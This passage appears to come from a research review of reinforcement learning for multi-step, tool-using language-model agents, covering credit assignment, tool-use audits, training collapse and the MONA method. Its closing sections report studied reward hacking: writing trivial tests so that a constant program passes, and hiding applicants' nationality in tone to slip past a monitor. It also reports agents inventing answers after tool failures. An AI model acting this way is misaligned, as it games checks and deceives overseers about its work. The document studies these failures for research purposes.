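Questions with several steps cause a different difficulty. For example, one question asks for the castle in the birthplace of the performer of *The Speckless Sky*. The model first has to learn that the performer is Jane Siberry, but the passage that names her doesn't mention the castle, Casa Loma. If a later search returns "Casa Loma", the method credits every earlier search, including the Siberry search and any pointless ones. Otherwise, the Siberry search gets no protection, even though it was a necessary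 step.

The 93.4% needs particular caution because the same string match was used both to help set the advantages in training and to measure the result. A model could raise its score by fetching text that is more likely to contain the answer somewhere. The rise in accuracy suggests that much of the extra text was useful. But even a passage that supports the answer shows only that the evidence was in the model's context, since the model may have been able to answer without the passage and not used it.

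### Indifference and noise

One reason a reward for the final answer can fail to encourage a search is that the search can't improve the answer. If the model already knows which way Earth orbits the Sun, its expected reward is the same whether or not it searches. More rollouts wouldn't change this, because the objective rewards only the answer. A developer who wants the model to find evidence anyway has to reward that too.

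Noise comes from estimating the gradient with only a few rollouts. As in the earlier example of two dependent searches, a useful search gets a penalty whenever a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and the credit it gets from other rollouts outweighs that penalty only on average. More rollouts or finer-grained credit would reduce noise but not indifference.

Wu, Xie and colleagues measured how often training penalizes good search steps in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). They counted a step as probably good if correct rollouts for the same question had retrieved all the documents it returned. By that standard, 44% of the penalized search steps from Qwen2.5-7B were probably good. The proportion was higher in early rounds, since more steps follow them that can go wrong. Human annotators judged 89 of 100 such steps helpful, so the standard seems reasonable.

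They then reduced each penalty according to the share of retrieved documents that correct rollouts had also found. If two of three documents qualified, a penalty of −1 became −0.33. With the reward unchanged, the average F1 score, which gives partial marks for overlapping words, rose from 52.6 to 56.3. That supports the idea that noisy credit was limiting the model's performance. But halving every penalty on search steps, good or bad, gave an average of 55.1. Wu and colleagues' full method, which also strengthens the credit for right answers, reached 56.7. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from gentler penalties in general, and a smaller part from identifying which searches deserved them.

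Wei and colleagues found that finer credit assignment helped much less with PPO, whose critic already estimates a separate advantage for each token, than with GRPO. PPO with only an outcome reward averaged 0.432 on seven question sets, and adding a judge model's score for each turn raised the average to 0.447. They also split each rollout into one-turn examples and trained each on its own reward, which is close to myopic training because it no longer connects the turns. The model then earned high scores for individual turns, but its answers averaged only 0.293.

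For code execution, the evidence doesn't show whether turn-level rewards help by assigning credit to individual turns or by changing the objective. Ding and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Turn-level rewards raised the average on two mathematics benchmarks from 43.9% to 46.2%, which was most of the gain, and the full method reached 46.9%. But the objective changed too. Their version of GRPO cancelled the reward for a correct answer if there was a formatting error anywhere, while the turn-level version deducted only 0.1 for the error.

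Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, ran a cleaner test, using simulated patients for whom the best possible behaviour is known. In the diagnostic task, a 4-billion-parameter medical model could ask about any of 18 findings, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before it chose one of five actions. The simulator's probabilities were known, so they could calculate the policy that earns the most reward, which asks 3.9 questions on average. The model asked 2.5 before training and 1.8 after GRPO with only the outcome reward, although its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285. Asking more questions could therefore have earned more reward, since the optimal policy asks about twice as many as the trained model did.

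Murphy and Saenz next gave extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The score on the original reward rose to 0.313, with 2.1 questions per case. The ranges over three training runs overlap, so the result modestly supports the view that better credit assignment can improve performance on the same objective.

The optimal policy also interprets every answer perfectly, which a small model does not. Until the model's later decisions improve, asking fewer questions may be close to the best it can do, as with the vision models that gave up their tools. Results from a second simulated task, choosing the intensity of a blood-thinning treatment, suggest the same, though each comes from a single run. With moderate extra credit, the model asked 2.7 questions, close to the optimal 2.8, but scored −0.036, worse than the −0.012 of the model trained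 on outcomes alone, which asked 1.4. Doubling the extra credit led to 4.1 questions and a score of −0.091.

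## Tests of whether tool results change the answer

A model can call a tool, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The string match that Liu and colleagues used can't rule this out. Testing whether a result mattered requires changing it and checking whether the answer changes too.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did this with six open models that can crop and enlarge a region of an image. The questions are about small details in large photographs, such as the material of a worker's glove. The whole image stays in the model's context, and the crop only shows part of it in more detail, so the model can always try to answer without it.

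### Removing the tool and corrupting its results

Wang and colleagues first compared each model's accuracy with and without the tool. For the test without it, they kept the model's weights and sampling settings but replaced its instructions with a short prompt that didn't mention tools. They then restored the tool but replaced every crop the model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The model could react by reasoning differently or calling the tool again.

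Three of the models gave these results on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions:

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 83.3% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 83.3% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy with random crops | 83.8% | 23.6% | 30.4% |
| Accuracy with random crops and a forced answer | – | 36.6% | 73.0% |
| Calls per question, real crops → random crops | 1.0 → 1.0 | 2.1 → 9.1 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
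| Rollouts that hit the limit of 12 calls, random crops | 0% | 84.8% | 59.2% |

DeepEyes's scores with real and random crops differ by about one question. This alone doesn't show that the model ignores its crops, because a model that inspected each crop and sensibly rejected the useless ones would get the same score. But real crops didn't improve DeepEyes's accuracy either. In one rollout, DeepEyes guessed that a glove was rubber and zoomed in to confirm it. Wang and colleagues returned random coloured noise instead of the crop, and DeepEyes described the glove's smooth texture as if the noise had shown it.

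Mini-o3 clearly reacts to the crops it gets. When a random crop didn't show the glove, it treated the crop as a miss and tried another region. Most rollouts repeated this until they reached the call limit, and a rollout that ends without an answer counts as wrong. The 64-point drop therefore reflects both the loss of useful close-ups and the retries that used up the calls. Two further runs with different random seeds gave 22.5% and 24.6%, so the drop does not depend on one seed.

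Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating the test and telling the model, once it reached the limit, that it had no calls left and must answer. This recovered 13 of Mini-o3's 64 lost points and 43 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 61. Missing answers thus explain most of Qwen3-VL-8B's loss but only a fifth of Mini-o3's.

Wang and colleagues consider the remaining drop consistent with a loss of useful evidence, but say other reactions may contribute. The accuracy without the tool suggests that those other reactions matter more. Mini-o3 gets 82.3% with no crops, so if random crops only deprived it of close-ups, its accuracy should have fallen to about that level, not to 36.6%. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from the irrelevant crops themselves, or from the long failed search they set off. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) argues for this kind of comparison, with a matched condition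 in which the agent gets no tool feedback, and reports that persistently misleading results can make tool use worse than no feedback.

The kind of corruption also matters. When the tool returned plain black images instead of random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%. In one rollout, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. A random crop looks like a normal result, so it gives the model less evidence that the tool has failed.

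Mini-o3's retries also show that its later calls depend on what earlier calls returned. Success rates and call counts couldn't establish this for the search models. However, a model can retry after a miss without planning ahead.

### Replacing one image

Corrupting a whole rollout changes everything that follows. For a narrower test, Wang and colleagues stopped at a single call and held the text up to and including the request fixed. They supplied either the real crop or a random one, added the marker that opens an answer, and read off the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. Their measure of confidence is the gap

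g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

and the crop's contribution, which they call Visual Evidence Gain (VEG), is

VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

averaged over three random crops. Suppose the gap is 0.10 before a call, 0.60 after the real crop and 0.25 after a random one. The call as a whole raised the gap by 0.50, but the content of the crop gets credit for only 0.35, since the model gained the other 0.15 from a crop of the wrong place.

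For DeepEyes, real crops raised the gap by an average of 0.412 and random crops by 0.359, which leaves a VEG of 0.053. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of random crops to the act of calling the tool, which might make the model more confident in an existing guess. The effect could also be partly an artefact, because the reading before the call requires the model to answer when it was about to do something else.

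Mini-o3's average VEG, 0.063, is barely higher than DeepEyes's, but its calls varied more. About 34% of them had a VEG above 0.1 or below -0.1, compared with 13% of DeepEyes's. Wang and colleagues call DeepEyes "structurally inactive", which is a slight overstatement, since it responded noticeably to about one crop in eight. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest average, 0.198, but 64% of its calls came when the gap already exceeded 0.95 and contributed practically nothing, while the rest averaged 0.55.

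VEG measures only the effect on an immediate answer, so it can miss what a result contributes to the next call. A crop of a street sign might help the model choose which end of the street to examine next but leave the answer options equally likely. The same can happen with the first of two dependent searches. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) examines this problem in multi-step Wikipedia searches by Qwen2.5-7B and concludes that a document's usefulness on its own doesn't predict its causal usefulness in the search.

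### Unused observations and badly planned calls

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to define two failures. In "Calling Without Looking", the model calls the tool but doesn't use the observation. A rollout counts as this if the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or ran into the limit. They call the remaining rollouts with tool calls "calibrated". On V*, the shares were:

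| | No call | Unused observations | Badly planned calls | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |

One fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts are calibrated, and these account for the model's entire gain from the tool. Mini-o3's calibrated rollouts account for 3.3 points of its 5.5-point gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that a minority of rollouts produces most of the benefit, while the overall score makes tool use look effective everywhere.

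That conclusion is partly built into the definitions. The gap measures confidence in the correct option, so a rollout can only count as calibrated if some crop pushed the model towards the right answer. The category of unused observations also includes crops that pushed the model away from it. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly, even the most helpful crop in the rollout had an average VEG of −0.43, so the model had looked at those crops and been misled by them. A call made when the model is already confident may be wasteful, but checking an answer isn't obviously a mistake.

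The categories have some independent support. The model had already written its final answer in its reasoning before the tool call in about 58% of the rollouts with unused observations, compared with about 28% of the calibrated rollouts.

Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome reward causes both failures, because it is the same whether the model uses or ignores a crop. They say this is a hypothesis, and that testing it would take training runs that differ only in the reward. DeepEyes, the clearest example of unused observations, fits the hypothesis poorly because its reward did not depend on the outcome alone. According to Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the developers of DeepEyes added a reward for using the tool.

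Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several rewards. With a reward for accuracy only, the model often skipped the tools in the examples they examined, or zoomed in once without changing its answer. With a DeepEyes-style bonus, it called tools more but often gave an answer before using them. The bonus raised the score on rotated and flipped documents from 62.6% to 71.1% and lowered accuracy on a set of chart questions from 37.6% to 35.2%. Their own method first rewards the model for using tools correctly, such as cropping an area that covers a labelled region, and only then rewards answers. It scored 77.3% on the documents and 38.8% on the charts. Because this method also learned from the extra labels, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome reward, but it suggests that rewarding the content of a tool call works better than rewarding the model just for making one.

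### Searching in response to an irrelevant cue

A tool call can also be triggered by something other than the need for a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt rather than the tool's results. They used GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter is useful. In each training run, they added a cue, such as a label that looks like an entry in a web index, to either all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems. The cue did not affect whether a question needed a tool.

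After training with a cue on the factual questions, the model received mathematics problems with and without the same cue. The table gives its search rates on GSM8K and on problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems:

| Cue | GSM8K, with / without cue | DeepMath, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 40.1% / 0.9% | 22.6% / 2.7% |
| Tag reading "reference" | 21.3% / 1.2% | 9.5% / 1.8% |
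| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 9.5% / 0.0% | 23.4% / 1.7% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by less than 2 points.

This is expected given how GRPO assigns credit. It makes a successful search more likely given everything in the prompt, and during training the cue was present whenever searching earned reward. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem, so the model could not lose reward by following it there. The effect persisted when only 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, but it disappeared at 70%.

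In the reverse experiment, attaching code-like cues to the mathematics problems did not make the model run Python on factual questions much more often than a model trained without them. Yang and colleagues think this is because of how well the model learned to use each tool. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems. The model had learned to use search well, but had apparently learned little about using Python. The meaning of the cue also matters, since code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

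The competence explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one tool the model learned to use with one it didn't, and search and Python differ in other ways. Each run also lasted only 30 steps and used a single seed. A cleaner test would give the same cue to checkpoints from one run, taken before and after the model became good at searching.

They then changed the reward so that each unnecessary call, as judged by another language model, GPT-5 Nano, reduced the reward by 0.5. With this penalty, no cue raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with the web-index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. This experiment is close to the comparison that Wang and colleagues ask for, because the data and the starting model stayed the same. But all the results for the penalized models come from mathematics, where they hardly searched. A penalty that discouraged every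 search would give the same search rates, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model still searched for facts when it needed them.

### Better tool use or better perception

When a model improves after training with a tool, it may have learned to use the tool, or it may simply have become better at the task. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two for crop-and-zoom. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Every 80 updates they tested the model twice, with the tool and without it. The change in accuracy with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

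change with tool = change without tool + change in the gap between them

The gap between accuracy with and without the tool accounted for 30% of the total change over the run for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, counting increases and decreases alike. Most of the learning therefore appeared in unaided perception. Qwen3-VL had learned to crop before the experiment began, and its advantage from the tool shrank as its unaided accuracy caught up, so its 22% was not a contribution to its improvement.

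Ma and colleagues also ran the same training without the tool, to check whether practice with it had improved unaided perception. For Qwen2.5-VL, final unaided accuracy was 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. Practice on the questions alone seems to have been enough to reach this accuracy. The result doesn't support Kim and colleagues' idea that early zooming helps a model reason unaided later, although their tasks and starting model were different.

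The gap depends on how many wrong answers the tool corrects and how many right answers it spoils. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool available, it corrects 8 of its 40 errors but gets 5 of the other 60 wrong, for a net gain of 3. If training reduces the 5 spoiled answers to 1, the net gain rises to 7 without any more corrections. Ma and colleagues found that training worked mainly by reducing spoiled answers. These declined in both models, while corrections levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and fell in Qwen3-VL, which had fewer errors left to correct.

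Describing the tool in the prompt caused some of the harm. When the prompt included the description but the software blocked calls, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. A tool-free prompt therefore removes the description as well as the crops, which complicates the first comparison in Wang and colleagues' audit. The effect is still too small to explain Mini-o3's fall from 82.3% to 36.6%.

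Outcome reward taught Qwen2.5-VL to correct some of its errors by zooming. The model trained with the zoom tool did so regularly, whereas the model trained without it almost never did when later given the tool. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the corrections that followed a tool call, and agreed that the model had used the crop much as a person would in 52 of 82 cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 174 of 187 for Qwen3-VL. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more. The model then corrected more errors but also spoiled more correct answers.

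Ma and colleagues also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, and where the tool didn't correct the answer. The model made no tool call on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 failures that did include a call, the model cropped the wrong region in 52 and cropped the right region but still answered incorrectly in 37. By this count, failing to call the tool when it was needed was a much more common problem than ignoring what the tool showed.

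### Small visual models and large text models

The vision models in these studies have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and *Spurious Tool Use* also used a small model, so the results may not hold for larger ones. OpenAI's o3 can also zoom in on images, but Wang and colleagues could not audit it because OpenAI doesn't reveal the model's token probabilities or let outsiders alter the intermediate images. The task limits generalization even more, because the models already answered more than 80% of the V* questions correctly without a tool and so could usually ignore a crop and still be right.

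Agents have less room to answer from memory in hard text searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares different agents on the same questions. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved the key evidence and others didn't, those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The study didn't alter the evidence, so better agents may simply have been better at both searching and answering. But agents that missed the evidence were right so rarely that memory can't have contributed much.

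Text models tend to follow search results that researchers have altered. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false answers in web results for 14 models, which adopted them 68.0% of the time on average. In the same test, four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, all of which now have successors, adopted about half of the false answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a tool, these four switched to the false answer 33.3–40.0% of the time. DeepEyes's insensitivity to its crops therefore doesn't seem typical of text models, whose more common problem may be relying on bad results.

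All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Trusting a search engine over memory is often sensible, especially for facts that change, but this one is fixed. When code output was corrupted, two Qwen reasoning models noted a conflict in 88–96% of the runs in which they then adopted the wrong number, and mentioned the right number in 64–73% of those runs. A reasoning trace that questions a result is therefore weak evidence that the model will reject it.

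Long outputs can also keep an agent from answering with a correct tool result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that run a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. When the software saved the output to files instead of placing it in the context, the agents computed the correct value about as often but answered with it less often. A test that checked only whether the tool had produced the correct value would not have detected this drop.

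In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) give the most direct evidence on how training affects text agents. They added eight paraphrases of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the true source in place. Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, four to five percentage points more often than the model it was trained from. The false paraphrases also reduced its searches from 2.49 to 1.89 per question, and copies of a true claim reduced them by almost the same amount. Like Mini-o3's retries, this shows that later calls depend on earlier results. Here, the model tended to stop searching once a passage stated an answer.

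They also deleted the evidence altogether, which makes abstaining the right response. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 47% of the time before training with an exact-match reward and 3–14% of the time afterwards, across three seeds. The reward is zero for both abstaining and answering wrongly, so a guess can only help. With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), or one in three for a penalty of 0.5. Most of the drop probably reflects a lower general willingness to abstain rather than a loss of sensitivity to evidence, because every model they tested abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact.

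## Training in environments that the model's actions change

A model can follow a bad search with a better query because searching doesn't change the collection, but if it overwrites the only copy of a file, it can't undo the mistake. If rewarding the final result teaches models to choose actions for their effect on later states, this should be easiest to see in tasks where actions have lasting consequences.

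### Moves with no way back

Researchers often study such tasks with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a marked square, the player can no longer win.

Errors that can't be undone can greatly reduce the model's chance of finishing a task with several steps. Suppose a task needs six correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. If every error is final, it succeeds 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. If it can retry each step once, the success rate rises to 0.99⁶ = 94%.

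Irreversible errors also make credit harder to assign. If a model playing Sokoban traps the box on its second move, no later move can change the result, yet GRPO gives all the later moves the same negative advantage as the second. Sokoban offers no illegitimate way to earn reward, so it can test whether training teaches foresight but not tampering.

### Early gains and repeated reasoning

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on Sokoban and three other tasks. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a slippery grid where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In WebShop, it searches an imitation online shop for a product that fits a description. The fourth task is a single-turn bandit in which the model chooses between two arms with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. One arm always gives a reward of 0.15, and the other gives a reward of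 1 a quarter of the time. In the tasks with several turns, the rewards from all turns add up to one score for the rollout.

The models improved on the bandit and Sokoban at first, and then their performance collapsed. The collapse came later with PPO than with GRPO on these two tasks, but sooner on Frozen Lake. On WebShop, where the model performed well from the start, it kept improving with both methods. The scores within a group of rollouts often became nearly identical before performance fell. In Frozen Lake with PPO, for example, the spread of scores dropped sharply around update 40, and the average reward collapsed around update 90.

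Wang and colleagues call this failure the "Echo Trap", because the models came to repeat the same reasoning. Before training, the model gave various reasons for preferring Dragon or Phoenix. By update 150, it gave nearly identical responses in which it said it would pick Dragon but not why. Dragon was the better arm, though, so always picking it was a good policy for that task. The task also had only one turn, so this kind of repetition can occur without lasting changes to an environment.

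In Sokoban, the model's reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. A version trained with written reasoning solved 21.5% of the puzzles, and a version trained without it solved 20.7%. Some of the reasoning was also wrong about the puzzle's state. In one rollout, the player stood directly below the box, but the model wrote that it had reached the target and needed to push the target to the right. It moved right twice, into a wall, and then up, which pushed the box into the target's row. It then wrote that the box was on its left, when it was directly above. Its moves to the left happened to take the player round to the correct side, and on the third turn it pushed the box onto the target.

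An outcome reward can't distinguish this rollout from one with accurate reasoning, so training can reinforce the mistaken thoughts along with the moves.

These results are weak evidence that outcome reward teaches foresight. The small model could apparently learn to play Sokoban far better than it did through its own attempts. When Wang and colleagues used supervised training on solutions found by a search algorithm, its success rate was 74.6%, compared with 20.3% for their best-stabilized reinforcement learning.

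### Reasoning that no longer depends on the puzzle

A model can also vary its wording while ignoring the task in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, developed a test for this. Let X be everything in the model's context before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of the reasoning, its entropy H(Z), splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

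Developers commonly monitor H(Z | X), the variety among responses to the same context. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information the reasoning carries about its context. It can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays high, which Wang and colleagues call "template collapse".

To detect it, they compute how likely the model would have been to write each piece of reasoning after every prompt in a batch, then check whether the reasoning is most likely after the prompt that actually produced it. "The box is two squares left of the target" fits some puzzles much better than others, but "I should move the box to the target" fits them all. If the reasoning ignores the puzzle, the check succeeds only by chance, which is one time in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts.

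During training, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure correlated with success at +0.39, while entropy correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. The measure is therefore a better warning sign than entropy, but still a moderate one. It also covers only the written reasoning, and a model that writes boilerplate may still choose moves that fit the puzzle. Sokoban scores were similar with and without reasoning, which suggests that written reasoning sometimes has little effect on the choice of moves.

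The proposed cause is a lack of variation in the scores. The task gradient, meaning the part of the update that comes from the rewards, can't be larger than a constant times their standard deviation within the group. Training usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for varied output, and both apply to every prompt whatever the scores are. When the rollouts all score about the same, these two terms dominate the update, and neither trains the model to respond to the particular puzzle. Groups with identical scores, like the 39 in the ALFWorld experiment, may therefore do some harm as well as wasting computation.

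Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the extra terms stayed flat. But the task gradient was still substantial for prompts whose rewards hardly varied, so random noise must affect it too.

To address this, they rank the prompts by reward variance before each update and keep the highest ones until they account for 90% of the total. If eight prompts had variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the total would be 16 and the threshold 14.4, so only the first three would remain. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the filter raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. Scores barely changed on two mathematics tasks where the model already scored above 90%. Another comparison in the paper gives 23.6% for the filtered model on Sokoban, so the size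 of the gain on that task is uncertain. With GRPO, the filter lowered the score on Frozen Lake by 3 points.

The evidence for the explanation is less consistent than the evidence for the filter. Wang and colleagues trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. The models solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the Sokoban puzzles, in order from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This fits the explanation, but prompts on which every rollout scores the same tend to be very easy or very hard, so the quarters also differed in difficulty. In another run, they kept every prompt but used only its best and worst rollouts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measured dependence on the input fell from 0.83 to 0.20. If input-independent reasoning were the main obstacle, the two measures should have risen or fallen together.

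### When the tool calls themselves break

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen models to call tools over several turns. One model's average score fell from 3.5% to 0, and the other's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

The immediate problem was that the special markers delimiting tool calls became too probable during training and began to appear in ordinary answers. Eventually the 1.5-billion-parameter model often opened a tool call and ended its turn at once, without naming a tool.

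The model could still use tools after training. On a different set of tasks, its score in its usual format fell from 31.6% before training to 0 afterwards, while its score in another format fell only from 26.0% to 24.8%. A low score after training is therefore poor evidence about what the model has learned, because reward can collapse while the ability stays largely intact.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training prevented the breakdown. The supervised training used questions the model had failed, and the two models reached 20.0% and 23.3%. Supervised training before reinforcement learning was less reliable, with one model reaching 17.3% and the other 0%.

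### Longer tasks that models did learn

Other environments gave much better results. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in five of them, with a single reward at the end of each rollout and no demonstrations beforehand. They also tried a version that began with a low limit on the number of turns and raised it as training progressed. These are the overall scores:

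| Environment | Before training | After RL | After RL with a rising turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft (making items from recipes) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (finding and moving objects in a grid) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |
| WebArena (tasks on imitation websites) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |

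The gains were largest in the simulated worlds with clear rules, where the model's actions change what it can do next. In TextCraft, for example, the model has to make intermediate items before it can make the final one. On the 25 tasks at the third of four difficulty levels, the untrained model completed none, and the two trained models completed 18 and 19. In one SciWorld rollout, the trained model picked up a banana tree, found its way through several rooms and put the tree in a purple box, as the task required.

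Some of the 49-point gain must come from learning which commands work rather than from better planning, because the untrained model often gave SciWorld invalid commands or tried to use objects that can't be used. When an interaction went wrong during an experiment, the trained model sometimes answered from memory instead of working out the problem and completing the procedure.

Long rollouts could still destabilize training. On the search questions, training with a limit of ten turns from the start improved faster at first than training with a limit of five, but then quickly collapsed. Training with the lower limit was stable but levelled off sooner. Searching doesn't change the collection, so irreversible actions can't have caused the collapse. The length of the rollouts and the difficulty of assigning credit across them are more likely causes.

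Training on much longer rollouts has also succeeded since, as with Kimi K3 in 2026. The collapses in small models are therefore better explained by particular training recipes than by a general limit on learning from long interactions.

### Changing the tools after training

A model that has learned why one action must come before another should be able to adapt when the order changes. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that involved looking up places and doing calculations. They trained one version to imitate correct rollouts and another with GRPO, using rewards for the final answer and its format. They then altered the tools in several ways.

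The GRPO model adapted well to many of the changes. It lost less accuracy than the imitation-trained model when random identifiers replaced the tool names. If a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the model switched to the replacement. When a calculation tool's description changed the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1, the model usually applied the new rule. When a new tool could do the work of several old ones, the model used that tool instead.

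A reversed tool order was much harder for both models. If a model needed a result from tool A to call tool B in training, it now needed a result from B to call A. Although the documentation explained this, both models' accuracy dropped sharply, and both often proceeded as if the old order still held.

This is some of the best evidence that outcome reward can teach a sequence of actions without teaching the reason for it. A model that worked backwards from the documented requirements would have reversed the calls. The GRPO model took the shortcut when one was available, so it wasn't following a rigid script, but recognizing one useful new tool is easier than reorganizing a whole plan. The experiment covers one 7-billion-parameter model, and its tools mostly return information, so it tests dependence between steps more than lasting changes to an environment.

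Lv and colleagues also made a necessary tool fail permanently, with no alternative. The imitation-trained model tended to ignore the error, while the GRPO model usually acknowledged it and then made up an answer. Every training task had a solution, so reporting that a task couldn't be solved had never earned a reward. The exact-match reward discouraged Search-R1 from abstaining in much the same way.

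After 800 training steps on data that included tool failures and refusals, the imitation-trained model declined 99.6% of the tasks that a tool failure had made impossible, compared with 0.2% without those examples. The researchers did not try the equivalent change for GRPO, which would be to include impossible tasks and reward the model for recognizing them.

### Stopping later reward from reaching earlier actions

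None of these experiments isolates the effect of passing later rewards back to earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues did so with MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward at its own step plus all later rewards. MONA credits it only with

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i and approvalᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

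The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps to get an unintended reward. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where this was possible and trained models with both methods in each, using the same feedback for both.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming task and then writes a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. Another language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how well they cover the task. The hack is to write correct tests that all have the same answer. If the task is to recognize prime numbers, for example, the model can test only primes, and a program that always returns "true" will pass. With some invented scores, the two methods compare as follows:

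| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to the tests, ordinary RL | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| All with the same answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests by 0.4, while MONA favours neither option. In the experiment, the model trained the ordinary way chose easy tests and earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of this flawed reward but wrote better programs. Both models tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from never encountering it.

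The second environment is a loan application task. The model must first rewrite the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model can therefore hack the reward by encoding nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

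Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. Its score rose above what is possible without knowing the nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications. The same swap left the MONA model's score unchanged. MONA reached roughly the best score available without nationality, so it gave up only the extra accuracy that came from breaking the rule.

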